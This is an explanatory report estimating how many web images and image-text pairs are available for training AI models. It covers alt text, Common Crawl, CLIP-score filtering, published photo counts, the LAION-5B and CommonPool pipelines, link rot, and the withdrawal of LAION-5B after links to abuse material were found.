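# How many web images and image-text pairs are available for training AI models

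## What is being counted?

AI models that recognise, describe or generate pictures learn mostly from images on web pages. Dataset builders usually collect each image with a short piece of text that came with it. Together they make an image-text pair, which counts as one training example. OpenAI trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on 400 million pairs, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). The image generator Stable Diffusion later drew on about two billion.

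Estimates of how many web images are available for training run from about a billion to more than ten trillion. The gap is this wide because the estimates cover different things, not because of measurement error. The low figures cover only captioned images that somebody judged good enough to train on, while the high ones cover photographs of all kinds, including those on phones and in private accounts, which dataset builders cannot reach.

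### Alt text as a ready-made caption

Paying people to write captions works, but it kept early collections small, as Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues point out in *LAION-5B* (2022): the hand-labelled MS-COCO dataset stopped at 330,000 examples. Larger datasets take text that already exists, and the usual source is alt text, the short description that a web page attaches to an image in its code. The code for a picture in an online shop might read:

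`<img src="kettle.jpg" alt="Blue enamel kettle with a wooden handle">`

The first part gives the image's address and the second gives its alt text. Screen-reader software reads the alt text aloud to blind visitors, and search engines use it to index a page without analysing the picture.

Neither use has anything to do with training AI, and this affects what the alt text contains. WHATWG's *Living Standard* (2025), the specification for HTML, says alt text should replace a missing image so that the page still reads smoothly. It forbids using alt text for captions. It also requires an empty alt attribute for decorative pictures, such as a painting of the Lady of Shalott placed above the poem. A dataset builder would probably want that painting paired with its title, but a correctly written page leaves its alt text empty.

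Page authors also leave many images without alt text. In its 2025 figures, the HTTP Archive, which measures how websites are built, found no alt attribute on 13–14% of images and an empty one on another 30%, leaving roughly 56% with any text. About a fifth of those texts are ten characters or fewer, and about 8.5% of alt texts end in a file extension such as .jpg, typically because a publishing tool inserted the file name. WebAIM (2025), an accessibility organisation that surveys a million popular home pages each year, found no alternative text on a somewhat higher share of images, 18.5%. Among the images that did have some, 13.4% had text like "image" or "blank", or text that repeated something nearby.

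Most of the large public counts rely on alt text, but text can also come from other sources. The RedCaps dataset uses captions that Reddit users wrote for their own posts, and a captioning model can write a description for an image that never had one. Whether an image counts as captioned therefore depends partly on the image and partly on what the dataset's builder decides to include.

### An archive of pages, and lists of addresses

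Those counts mostly start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes a snapshot about once a month. Its October 2026 snapshot holds 2.16 billion pages.

Common Crawl's archive holds almost none of the pictures on the pages it covers. In a thread on its public forum, *Get the links to all files of a certain type* (John, 2023), a user asked whether the archive indexes JPG and PNG files, and the Common Crawl engineer Sebastian Nagel answered no. Common Crawl tries hard to avoid fetching images, and HTML pages made up around 98% of the addresses it crawled. The archive does keep the page code, which contains the image addresses.

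Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024) describes three kinds of file. WARC files hold the full record of each page, WET files hold only its plain text, and WAT files hold its metadata and links. Dataset builders use the WAT files because they list the image tags and are far quicker to process. In the August 2026 snapshot, the WAT files took up 13.92 tebibytes compressed, compared with 84.78 tebibytes for the WARC files.

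After extracting an image's address and alt text, the builder still has to download the image from the website that hosts it. *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) describes volunteers doing this for months for LAION, a group that publishes open training data. The images took up about 10 terabytes, even at 256 by 256 pixels each. Because the images remain under their owners' copyright, LAION kept that version for internal use and released a 50-gigabyte list of addresses and captions. Anyone else who wants the images must download them again. With LAION's software, one machine with a fast internet connection can download 100 million images in 20 hours, so the full list would take three or four days.

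In *DATACOMP*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) released a larger collection in the same form. Each row typically gives the image's address, text, height and width, and some automatic scores. The headline size of such a dataset is therefore its number of rows. Users can download only the images that websites still serve, and that number falls over time as web addresses stop working, a process called link rot. A website can also put a different picture at the old address, so Gadre and colleagues publish a digital fingerprint of every file to help users detect replacements.

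### The CLIP score

Since so much alt text is useless as a caption, builders need a cheap way to test whether a text fits its picture, and most have used CLIP for it. CLIP has two parts. One turns an image into a list of numbers, the other turns a text into a list of the same length, and training pushes the two lists together when image and text belong to the same pair and apart when they don't. The CLIP score is the cosine similarity of the two lists. *Unifying Vision-Language Latents for Zero-label Image Caption Enhancement* (2025) writes it out in the standard form, which with *I* for the image's list and *T* for the text's list is:

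$$\text{score} = \frac{I \cdot T}{\|I\|\,\|T\|}$$

The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Real lists have hundreds of entries, but this example uses three. If CLIP turns the kettle picture into (2, 1, 2) and the text "Blue enamel kettle with a wooden handle" into (1, 2, 2), the top line is 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8. Each list has length √9 = 3, so the score is 8/9, or about 0.89. If the alt text were "IMG_2047.jpg" instead, and CLIP turned it into (2, 1, −2), the top line would be 4 + 1 − 4 = 1. The lengths would still be 3, so the score would drop to 1/9, or about 0.11.

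In principle the score can run from −1 to 1. In practice it stays in a much narrower band, which is why the cut-offs that builders use look oddly low. *CLIPScore* (2021) reports no negative value in any of four collections of captions, and multiplies the raw figure by 2.5 to spread the results more evenly between 0 and 1. On that stretched scale a raw 0.3 becomes 0.75. (Some papers use the name CLIPScore for the stretched number and some for the raw one. Dataset cut-offs refer to the raw one.)

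LAION discarded all pairs scoring below 0.3 for its 400-million-pair dataset. Schuhmann says the team tried several cutoffs, compared them with human judgements, and found that 0.28 or 0.29 often looked fine too. For the later LAION-5B, the group lowered the cutoff to 0.28 for English and 0.26 for other languages. The number of "good" pairs on the web therefore depends partly on which cutoff is chosen.

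The test seems to remove bad captions. In a hand check of 3,456 samples from the 400-million set, the team found only three bad ones. But they checked only pairs that had passed, so the check doesn't show how many decent pairs the cut-off removed. A cut-off chosen for one version of CLIP also may not suit another, which may spread its scores differently. One way to avoid this problem is to rank the pairs by score and keep a top share. Gadre and colleagues got their best results from score filtering when they kept roughly the top 30% of their collection.

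### Counts that are easy to confuse

A stock is the total that exists at a given date. A yearly figure counts only what people added, without subtracting what they deleted. Common Crawl shows how much the two can differ. Its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the month's snapshot covers 2.14 billion pages, of which 0.7 billion have addresses that no earlier crawl had visited, while the other two thirds had been visited before. Adding up a year of snapshots would give about 25 billion pages, with many of them counted several times.

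Training figures can mislead in a similar way. A model reported as "trained on 13 billion images" may have used fewer than half a billion different ones, because the figure may refer to "samples seen", the number of examples a model processes, counting every repeat. Gadre and colleagues fix this number at 12.8 billion for their largest experiments, which a model can reach with two passes over 6.4 billion pairs or four passes over 3.2 billion. The original CLIP was trained on a dataset of 400 million pairs, repeated about 32 times, for a total of about 13 billion samples.

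Counting pairs also differs from counting images, because one photograph with two captions makes two pairs. LAION's 400-million-pair set treats two rows as duplicates only if both the web address and the text match, so the same picture counts again if it appears with a new caption or at a second address. A count of pairs can therefore overstate the number of distinct images but not understate it. The size of the overstatement is hard to tell without comparing the pictures themselves.

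### From the camera to the training set

Most published figures belong to one of seven levels. The sizes below are rough orders of magnitude.

| Level | What it includes | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Taken | Every photograph, including those deleted a second later | Trillions |
| Stored | Whatever remains on phones, disks and servers | Trillions |
| Posted online | Anything uploaded for someone else to see, even in private | Hundreds of billions or more |
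| Publicly reachable | Images on pages that a crawler can open | A hundred billion or more |
| Captioned | Reachable images with some text attached | Tens of billions to a hundred billion |
| Downloadable | Captioned images whose address still works | Tens of billions |
| Kept after selection | Pairs that pass tests of quality, safety and relevance | Billions |

The estimates in the top three rows are the least certain, but the fourth can be roughly checked. WebAIM counted 58.6 images on the average popular home page, and at that rate 2.16 billion pages would have about 127 billion images. That is probably too high for a single snapshot, because home pages tend to have more images than other pages and a site's logo appears on every page. But a single snapshot covers only part of the web. The fifth row is better supported, since Gadre and colleagues extracted about 88 billion different combinations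 of address and text from the snapshots of 2014 to 2022.

The levels don't nest perfectly, because logos, drawings, screenshots and computer-generated pictures aren't photographs and so enter at the second or third level. Still, following two ordinary pictures down the table shows where images are lost.

If a tourist takes five photographs of a harbour and deletes four, all five still count as photographs taken. The phone copies the remaining photograph to an online backup, so there are now two stored files but only one stored photograph. If the tourist then sends it to a family group chat, some estimates of images shared online would include it, but crawlers can't open the chat to collect it for a public dataset.

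If the tourist had put the photograph on a public photo-sharing site instead, it would probably have fallen one level further down. WHATWG's standard gives photo-sharing sites as an example of pages where users may not have supplied suitable alt text, and it allows such a site to show the user's caption in a separate element beneath the picture. Visitors would then see "Last night in Split", but software that reads only alt attributes would miss it. If the site used "IMG_2047.jpg" as the alt text, the photograph would count as captioned. It would pass LAION's first test, which requires at least five characters of text, but would very likely fail on its CLIP score.

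The shop's kettle photo gets much further. The photographer takes forty shots, and the shop stores one and posts it on a public page with a description so that search engines will find it. Common Crawl records the image's address and alt text. A dataset builder can download the picture while the kettle is on sale, but someone using the same list of addresses two years later may find that the shop has dropped the product and deleted the file.

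If the download succeeds, LAION drops the image if its file is under 5 kilobytes, which would remove a small thumbnail of the kettle but keep the full-size picture. One of the simpler filters that Gadre and colleagues tried requires an English caption of more than two words and an image more than 200 pixels on its shorter side, so alt text reading just "Kettle" would fail, and so would a good description in Czech. A picture that meets all these conditions must still pass the CLIP cut-off, which removed around 90% of LAION-5B's candidates. The kettle picture has a decent chance of passing because it shows a plain object and has a caption that names it. If thirty retailers use the manufacturer's photograph, it may take up thirty rows in the list, and only comparing the images themselves will reduce those rows to one.

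## How many images exist, and how many are online?

The top rows of that table depend heavily on Rise Above Research, a market-research firm that sells forecasts to the photo industry. It estimates that people took about 1.6 trillion photos in 2023. Its 2025 edition forecasts more than 2.5 trillion a year by 2029, which The Dead Pixels Society's *Rise Above Research estimates more than 2.5 trillion images will be taken* converts to more than 300 per person worldwide. The same edition puts the total number of saved photos at over 12 trillion in 2025. The firm's estimate for 2024 was over 11 trillion, according to The Dead Pixels Society's *Rise Above Research estimates more 2.3 trillion images to be taken worldwide*. If the saved total grows by about a trillion a year while people take nearly two trillion, roughly one photo disappears for every two taken. Both totals are loosely rounded, so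 the true ratio could be quite different.

It's hard to check any of this, because the reports are behind a paywall. In *How many photos?*, the Substack writer dmalitz describes finding the 2021 edition, nine pages with four tables and four figures, on sale for $1,999 and deciding not to buy it. The public estimates that dmalitz collected instead (1.5 trillion photos in 2022, 1.6 trillion in 2023 and 1.72 trillion in 2024) seem to come from surveys. In its *Latest Research Reports*, which runs to November 2026, Rise Above Research still asks buyers to get in touch by email. The newest headline figures in the trade press appear to come from the 2025 edition.

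### Photutorial and its critic

The other widely quoted count comes from Photutorial, a photography website. PetaPixel's *The Number of Photos Taken in 2025* (2025) reports Photutorial's estimates of 2.1 trillion photos taken in 2025 and 14.3 trillion in existence. Photutorial's author, Matic Broz, lists Rise Above's 2021 forecast as a source, so the two counts aren't independent. Broz's estimates are higher, though, with 1.94 trillion photos taken in 2024 against dmalitz's 1.72 trillion.

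In byThom's *The Numbers Don't Add Up*, the photography writer Thom Hogan called the figures in an earlier version of Photutorial's page "junk statistics". Hogan noticed that the page gave a worldwide average of 20 photos a day, almost the same as the 20.2 for American smartphone users, while Europeans took only 4.9. The shares for smartphones and cameras added up to 99.5%, which left billions of photos not attributed to any device. Photutorial gave a total of 1.2 trillion photos for 2021, but one of its own sources gave 1.12 trillion. It also counted 12.4 trillion photos in all of history but about 12 trillion since 2013, leaving only some 0.3 or 0.4 trillion for all the years before.

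The 99.5% is probably due to rounding, but the objection about history is valid. Mylio, which makes photo-organising software, reports that people took over 8.6 trillion photos in the 2010s, seven times as many as in the decade before. This implies about 1.2 trillion in the 2000s alone. Film adds less than one might expect. Kodak estimated worldwide sales of 2.2 billion rolls in 1998, and at about 27 frames a roll, dmalitz calculates 60 billion pictures for that year, which was probably near the peak.

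The newer version of the page has problems of its own. Its yearly figures for 2013 to 2024 add up to 15.4 trillion, more than the 14.3 trillion photos it says existed in 2024, and Broz doesn't mention any allowance for deleted photos. The daily figure of 5.3 billion matches the 2024 total, not the 2.1 trillion for 2025 that it accompanies. Broz also expects Google to index 382 trillion images by 2030, in a world with "at least 30 trillion" photos. (Perhaps 382 billion was meant.)

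Both sources estimate that people take between about 1.7 and 2.1 trillion photos a year in the mid-2020s. An error of about 20% hardly matters for AI training, because far more than 20% of photos are visible only to the person who took them.

Many of these photos are private files in Google Photos, an online backup service. PetaPixel's *Google Photos Turns 10, Now Hosts Over 9 Trillion Photos and Videos* (2025) reports 1.5 billion monthly users, or about 6,000 files each. If Rise Above is right about 12 trillion saved photos, Google's 9 trillion files would be about three quarters of them, leaving a quarter for every other service, phone and hard disk. That seems too little, but Google's total includes videos and may count the same picture twice when two family members both back it up.

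### Epoch's 2022 estimate

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the research institute Epoch, estimates the stock of images to project when AI developers would run out of them. The estimate is based on uploads, which are closer to what a dataset builder might collect than a count of photos taken.

The team begins with social media. In 2015 people shared about 3.2 billion pictures a day on Instagram, Snapchat, WhatsApp and Facebook, and the team extrapolates this to between 5 and 20 billion a day for 2022. Because people share the same picture more than once, the team divides by 5 to 15 shares per image and arrives at 170 billion to 1 trillion different images a year. Combining the extremes directly would give a wider range, 120 billion to 1.5 trillion, so the team presumably treated the inputs as probability distributions.

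They add YouTube to this, counting each second of video as one image and assuming that 10% to 50% of the hours contain usable pictures. This gives them 120 to 620 billion images a year. The upload rate they cite, 500 hours of video a minute, would give 95 to 470 billion. Their range fits a rate of about 650 hours a minute.

The middle of each range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 410 billion for social media and 270 billion for YouTube, or 680 billion together. To get from one year's uploads to a stock, Villalobos and colleagues assume that output grows in proportion to the number of internet users. The stock in 2022 is then:

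$$\text{stock} = 680\text{ billion} \times \sum_{t \le 2022} \frac{\text{internet users in year } t}{\text{internet users in 2022}}$$

The growth curve for internet use in the paper's later version gives a sum of about 11, and so a stock of roughly 7.5 trillion images.

The team also extends an outside estimate of 50 to 200 billion images in 2022, using the same method. Multiplying its midpoint of 100 billion by 11 gives 1.1 trillion. A plain average of the two stocks would be 4.3 trillion, close to the 4.36 trillion median of the paper's combined estimate.

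The paper gives the lower bound of the combined estimate as 8.11 × 10¹², or 8.11 trillion, which must be an error because it is higher than the median. The intended figure was probably 8.11 × 10¹¹, or 0.811 trillion, which would fit well with the rough reconstruction above.

The outside estimate has a more serious problem. Villalobos and colleagues credit it to "Rise Apart Research", but the footnote links to Rise Above's 2021 forecast and to Photutorial's page. Rise Above's published figure for 2022 is about 1.5 trillion photos, at least seven times the top of the range. The team may have taken a different number from the Photutorial page, such as its count of 136 billion images on Google, which falls inside the range, but this is a guess. Using 1.5 trillion wouldn't really fix the calculation, because that figure covers every photo taken, while the rest of the model is meant to count uploads.

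In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) use this stock and the growth of training datasets to project that developers will exhaust the supply of images between 2030 and 2060. They say they spent less time on the vision models than on the language models, and that readers should treat the stocks as "lower bounds rather than accurate estimates".

Epoch's 2022 projection of demand is also out of date. Its growth rates implied 4 to 6 billion images for early 2025, but Google's WebLI-100B dataset has 100 billion image-text pairs.

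### Ten trillion images, and their worth in text

In 2024 Epoch AI used a simpler method and got a larger number. In an analysis of whether AI training can keep growing until 2030, it says the number of images on the internet may be close to 10 trillion. In a note, it cites the same 2021 Rise Above forecast for the figure that people take on the order of 1 trillion photos a year, so the estimate amounts to about ten years of photos at that rate.

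This figure is about right as a count of photos taken. Mylio's figure for the 2010s is 8.6 trillion, and Photutorial's yearly figures for 2014 to 2023 add up to 12.8 trillion. But it doesn't show how many photos are on the internet, because the note doesn't exclude photos that people deleted or that never left a phone, and it doesn't separate private backups from public web pages.

Extrapolating from 2013 data, Broz estimates that people share very roughly 14 billion images a day on social media. WhatsApp and Snapchat account for 10.7 billion of these, mostly in private messages. Facebook and Instagram account for about 3.4 billion a day, or 1.2 trillion a year. If each image is shared 5 to 15 times, as Epoch assumed in 2022, that is only 80 to 250 billion different images a year, many of them visible only to friends. Ten years at that rate would give 0.8 to 2.5 trillion different images.

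A count of photos taken also errs in the other direction, because it misses images that were never photographs. These seem unlikely to offset the first error, but nobody in this chain of sources has counted them.

To compare the supply of images with the supply of text, Epoch AI converts both into tokens, the units of data that a language model processes. In English, a token is about 0.8 of a word. The number of tokens in an image depends on how much the model compresses it. Epoch AI starts from a method that encodes an image in 32 tokens, then lowers this to 22 because those tokens come from a smaller dictionary than text tokens and so each carry less information. Ten trillion images at 22 tokens each is 220 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's published total of roughly 400 trillion also includes about 10 trillion seconds of video, at 22 tokens per second.

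The figure of 22 tokens per image is very uncertain, and Epoch AI gives a range of 2 to 290. Chameleon-34B, a model that handles text and images, uses 1,024. The table applies these rates to 10 trillion images and, for comparison, to 136 billion, the number Photutorial attributes to Google Images.

| Tokens per image | 10 trillion images | 136 billion images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 trillion | 0.3 trillion |
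| 22 | 220 trillion | 3 trillion |
| 290 | 2,900 trillion | 39 trillion |
| 1,024 | 10,240 trillion | 139 trillion |

Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text. Ten trillion images could add anywhere from 4% of that amount to nearly six times it, depending on which value in Epoch's range is used for tokens per image. Even at 290 tokens each, 136 billion images would add less than a tenth. Images could therefore contribute about as much as text only if trillions of them are available, and the evidence for that is weak.

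In a later version of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues use a similar method to estimate 300 trillion tokens for images. They take 3 tokens per image as a minimum, note that image models often use hundreds, and choose 30 as a reasonable middle value. They mention "a couple trillion" photos a year, but 300 trillion tokens over ten years works out to 1 trillion photos a year.

### Counting from the public side

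The number of images in a search engine's index is closer to the number a dataset builder can reach, because search engines also have to find images on open pages. Google used to publish the size of its image index. Weintraub (2010), in *Google event*, reported the company's figures of 250 million images in 2001, 1 billion in 2005 and 10 billion in 2010.

Google has published no official count since. The widely repeated figure of 136 billion is Photutorial's own estimate for 2023. Broz says that Google doesn't disclose the number, but doesn't explain how the estimate was made. When PetaPixel repeated the figure in 2025, it left out the date and the word "estimated". *Celebrating 25 years of visual search innovation* (Kellett, 2026), Google's anniversary history of Google Images, doesn't give a count.

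The figure of 136 billion could still be right, since the index would have to grow by only about 22% a year from 2010, much slower than its tenfold growth over the previous five years. But the figure doesn't support any estimate more exact than "probably more than 10 billion".

TinEye, a search engine that finds copies of a picture, had approximately 79 billion images in its index in 2026, according to Archivarix, a web-archive service. On its help page, TinEye claims only "billions of images" and says it typically leaves out social media because most of those sites prohibit indexing. The index therefore gives a rough count of the images a crawler has found on the open web, excluding most of Facebook and Instagram.

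Another approach is to multiply the number of web pages by the number of images on each. In the later version of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues estimate the pages in Google's index by searching for 100 words whose frequency on the web they know, then working back from the number of results Google reports. The median is 250 billion pages, with a 95% range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. (Google's ordinary web interface reports about half as many results as the programming interface they used, so the method isn't very stable.)

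At WebAIM's 58.6 images per home page, 250 billion pages would hold nearly 15 trillion images. This total is weak support for Epoch's 10 trillion because picture-heavy home pages and repeated logos inflate it, as they inflated the count for a single Common Crawl snapshot.

Common Crawl allows a better estimate of captioned images per page. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that it contains 75 billion unique page addresses, and Gadre and colleagues found about 88 billion distinct pairs of image address and text in it, or roughly 1.2 per page. If the rest of Google's index has a similar ratio, the index contains about 290 billion captioned images. The range is 120 billion to 1.4 trillion, which reflects only the uncertainty about the number of pages. The HTTP Archive found accompanying text for about 56% of images, so including images without text would raise the central estimate to around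 520 billion.

This estimate is crude because the two Common Crawl counts cover slightly different years and the total still includes duplicates. But it is within a factor of four of both search-index figures for captioned images, and far below 10 trillion. The evidence seems to support a total of hundreds of billions of public images much better than one in the trillions.

### AI-generated images

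Image generators now add to the supply, but counts of their output are patchy. In the most quoted one, from 2023, the image company Everypixel estimated that people had made 12.5 billion images with Stable Diffusion and 964 million with Midjourney. For Midjourney, it used server data showing 20 to 40 jobs a second, which it converted to 2.5 million images a day since the launch in July 2022. Stable Diffusion is open-source software that many companies run, so Everypixel had no single server to check. The company said its work relied on "available data and extrapolations".

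The TweakTown article that reports this is titled *AI has produced more images in 1 year than cameras have over 150 years*. The comparison can only be true of photography's first 150 years, since people took about 60 billion pictures on film in 1998 alone.

Company figures from 2025 are larger. According to SQ Magazine, users of Adobe's generator Firefly had made 22 billion "assets" by 24 April 2025 and another 2 billion in roughly two months. Some assets may not be pictures, so these totals are an upper limit on the number of Firefly images. SQ Magazine also repeats the old Stable Diffusion figure of about 12.6 billion images and says it makes up 80% of all AI-created imagery. The 12.6 billion and the 80% can't both be right if most of Firefly's 24 billion assets are images. The 80% is probably left over from 2023.

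At a billion images a month, Firefly's output would equal less than 1% of the photographs people take. If users published everything they made, a year of that output would equal about 15% of TinEye's reported index of web images. They surely don't, but neither Adobe's total nor Everypixel's shows what share ends up on open pages. In July 2026, Google announced that it was adding image generation to the AI summaries at the top of its search results, but it didn't say how many images its users make.

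## How many image-text pairs have been collected, and can they still be downloaded?

Counts of collected pairs are more reliable than estimates of how many images exist, because dataset builders can count the rows in their lists. The two best-known public lists are LAION-5B, from 2022, with 5.85 billion pairs, and CommonPool, which Gadre and colleagues released in 2023, with 12.8 billion. Both come from Common Crawl, but their builders discarded pairs at different stages, so the totals are not directly comparable.

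### Building LAION-5B

Schuhmann and colleagues took image addresses and alt text from Common Crawl's WAT files. A language detector sorted the texts into English, other languages, and texts whose language it couldn't identify with confidence. Many in the last group are just names of products or places.

The team downloaded the images with about 300 small cloud machines, each of which could try 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. Together they could try 290 to 430 million links a day, so 50 billion links would take roughly four to six months.

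The team removed very short texts, very small files, and images that were redundant, very large or potentially malicious. Finally, it filtered the remaining pairs by CLIP score, with cut-offs of 0.28 for English and 0.26 for all other languages. These cut-offs aren't directly comparable because the team scored the other languages with a separate multilingual version of CLIP.

This last step left 2.32 billion English pairs, 2.26 billion in more than 100 other languages and 1.27 billion in no identifiable language, out of the original 50 billion images. Russian was the most common of the other languages, at 10.6%. The team kept most sexual or otherwise offensive images and tagged them so that users could decide for themselves. About 3% of the images are tagged as sexual.

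### Building CommonPool

Gadre and colleagues used every Common Crawl snapshot from 2014 to November 2022. The table shows how many pairs they had at each step.

| Step | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Distinct combinations of image address and text | 88 billion |
| Downloads attempted | 40 billion |
| Images downloaded | 16.8 billion |
| Left after the safety filter | 13.6 billion |
| Left after removing overlap with test sets | 13.1 billion |
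| Released | 12.8 billion |

Two of these drops were unrelated to the images themselves. The team never tried to download images from the other 48 billion addresses, and it randomly selected 12.8 billion of the final 13.1 billion.

The largest real loss is in downloading, where 58% of attempts produced no usable image. Some of the addresses came from pages Common Crawl had visited eight years earlier.

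The safety filter removed another 19%. It dropped a pair if a language model scored the text above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 for any of several faults, such as threats or obscenity, or if an image classifier labeled the picture sexually explicit. The team set the image classifier to be strict. In a check on 40,000 images, it flagged 14.4%, while Google's commercial detector flagged 3.5%. The 19% therefore reflects the team's caution more than the share of the web that is unsafe, and a looser filter would have kept perhaps a billion or two more pairs.

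Finally, the team removed images that closely matched pictures in its planned tests, since a model shouldn't be tested on pictures it has already seen. The list still contains duplicates because this step didn't compare the pool's images with one another.

### Why 5.85 billion and 12.8 billion don't compare

LAION-5B's 5.85 billion pairs are what remained after a CLIP-score cut-off, while CommonPool's 12.8 billion had no such filter. If the cut-off removed the same share of CommonPool as it did of LAION's candidates, about 1.5 billion pairs would remain. CommonPool could therefore easily have fewer pairs than LAION-5B in which the text fits the picture.

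The two totals can't be added together either, because the collections overlap. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, point out that CommonPool's builders acknowledge a substantial overlap with LAION-5B. When Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, combined public collections into a new dataset, they left out DataComp-1B, a filtered selection from CommonPool, because so much of it was already in LAION and another collection, COYO.

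### From 88 billion addresses to 29 billion pairs

CommonPool's figures also allow an estimate of how many pairs its builders would have had if they had tried all 88 billion addresses. Applying the success rate of their downloads gives:

$$88\text{ billion} \times \frac{16.8}{40} \approx 37\text{ billion}$$

The safety filter and the removal of test images then reduce this to:

$$37\text{ billion} \times \frac{13.1}{16.8} \approx 29\text{ billion}$$

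(The second step uses 13.1 billion because the cut to 12.8 billion was a random draw.)

The calculation assumes that the 48 billion untried addresses are like the 40 billion tried ones, which seems safe because Gadre and colleagues shuffled the list before downloading. Rounding matters a little more. If "about 40 billion" attempts meant 38 billion, the downloadable total would be 39 billion, and if it meant 42 billion, the total would be 35 billion. The result also depends on the downloading software, since a website may block a bulk downloader but show the same picture to a person. The total is for early 2023 and includes repeated pictures.

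Two other figures suggest that 37 billion isn't too high. In *Data Filtering Networks*, a paper from Apple and the University of Washington, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) combined CommonPool with 30 billion other web images, for a total of about 42 billion. They describe the added images only as "non-DataComp web-scraped images", so some may come from pages that Common Crawl never visited. LAION's starting figure of 50 billion is higher still. Schuhmann and colleagues collected their images somewhat earlier, when more of the links would have worked, but their figure may include failed downloads or repeats.

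Nobody seems to have published a full count of the later snapshots. *WAON* (2025), a Japanese dataset, contains 155 million pairs from six snapshots, but that number covers only one language and what was left after filtering and deduplication, so it's too narrow to estimate the full count from.

By a rough estimate, the total of 88 billion pairs has probably passed 100 billion by now. Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot had 0.7 billion pages with new addresses. At the earlier ratio of about 1.2 pairs per page, those pages would add 0.8 billion new pairs, and a year of similar snapshots would add around 10 billion. The newer links should also work more often than those from 2014. However, Hong and colleagues note that many websites have told AI crawlers to stay away since 2023. Common Crawl follows such instructions, so its recent snapshots may be missing sites that the older ones covered.

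### Other collections

Several other collections are similar in size, but their sizes are counts of different things. COYO-700M, also from Common Crawl, is an ordinary list of images with alt text. Aubin and colleagues report that it has 747 million images.

Page-level collections such as MINT-1T and OmniCorpus, both from 2024, keep images where they appeared in a document's text. The images don't need alt text because the surrounding paragraphs are used instead. These collections can therefore include images that LAION and CommonPool skipped, but the nearby text may not describe the image at all.

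Meta's MetaCLIP 2 (2025) extended CLIP-style training from English to the whole web. The 29 billion figure for its largest models is the number of samples seen in training, including repeats. It matches the 29 billion estimated above only by coincidence.

Meta also has images that public dataset builders can't easily collect. For its image model *DINOv3* (2025), the company gathered about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts and selected 1.689 billion of them as a balanced training set. The model learns from images alone, so it didn't need captions. Photutorial roughly estimates that people share 3.4 billion images a day on Facebook and Instagram. At that rate, 17 billion images is about five days of sharing, so Meta could presumably have gathered many more.

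| Collection | Size | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| COYO-700M | 747 million | Images with alt text |
| MINT-1T | 3.4 billion | Images within running text |
| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion | Pairs that passed a CLIP-score cut-off |
| OmniCorpus | 8.6 billion | Images within running text |
| CommonPool | 12.8 billion | Pairs with no CLIP-score cut-off |
| DINOv3 pool | 17 billion | Instagram images, captions not needed |
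| MetaCLIP 2 | 29 billion | Samples seen, including repeats |
| Apple's pool | 42 billion | CommonPool plus other web images |
| WebLI-100B | 100 billion | Google's image-text pairs |

### How many links still work

CommonPool's builders dropped any image that failed to download, so every image on the list was online when they made it, around March 2023. Later download attempts therefore measure link rot fairly directly. Three teams have reported results for CommonPool or other DataComp lists.

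| Source | Links tried | Downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, April 2025 | 12.8 million | 78.6% |
| Lee and colleagues, published November 2025 | 128.0 million | 76.8% |
| Oh and colleagues, up to April 2026 | 371.8 million | 76.1% |

The middle row comes from *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025), and the last row comes from *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026).

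Losing 21.4% in just over two years is about 11% a year. At that rate, only 70% of the links would have worked by April 2026, but Oh and colleagues could still download 76.1%. The loss may have slowed because the least stable websites disappeared early. The teams also tried different sets of links from different machines, so a gap of a few percentage points may not reflect a real slowdown.

If the 76% rate holds across CommonPool, about 9.7 billion of its 12.8 billion pairs can still be downloaded. The same rate would reduce the 29 billion estimate to about 22 billion, not counting any pairs from newer snapshots. LAION-5B has probably lost a similar share or more, because its links come from the same archive and are at least as old on average.

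In Hong and colleagues' sample, 2.7 million links failed. Of these, 1.5 million pointed to websites from which no images would download, and most of the largest such sites no longer load at all. The lost images had slightly higher CLIP scores than the surviving ones, which suggests that link rot isn't just removing low-quality pairs.

Some images that fail to download are still online. Hong and colleagues attribute 19.0% of their failures to a lack of permission, and found that some of these images loaded when they opened the links by hand. The servers had probably recognised the download program and blocked it. In Oh and colleagues' attempt, refusals made up about 27% of failures, roughly the same share as pages not found. Blocking may be increasing, but the two attempts used different links, so comparing them can't establish that.

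Oh and colleagues got a usable image from only 39.6% of the links they tried. Another 34.9% led to images that they downloaded but discarded because the shorter side was under 256 pixels. A model that only needs to recognise objects could use many of these smaller images, so the usable share depends on what the images are for.

Some images can still be downloaded even though the website's terms restrict scraping. Lee and colleagues read the terms of service of the 50 web domains that supply the most English-language images in their smaller sample. These domains supply about 45% of the images, and over 60% of those images come from sites whose terms restrict scraping. At least a quarter of the English-language images that still download therefore come from such sites. The true share is probably higher, because the team didn't check the thousands of smaller domains.

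### Withdrawals

Besides losing images gradually to link rot, a dataset can become unavailable all at once if its publisher withdraws the list of links. LAION withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December 2023, after David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). His report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), used several methods, including matching the images' digital fingerprints against those of known abuse images and running classifiers to find new candidates. Of the dataset's 5.85 billion links, Thiel identified 1,008 that led to confirmed or likely abuse material.

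LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) says it checked its list against more than 16 million fingerprints from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and a Canadian child-protection organisation, as well as Thiel's. It had computed fingerprints for its images in early 2023, so it could find matches without opening the images. It removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008.

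LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, because many of the links were probably dead by then. But that bound covers only material these organisations already knew about, since an abuse image that nobody had reported would have no fingerprint to match.
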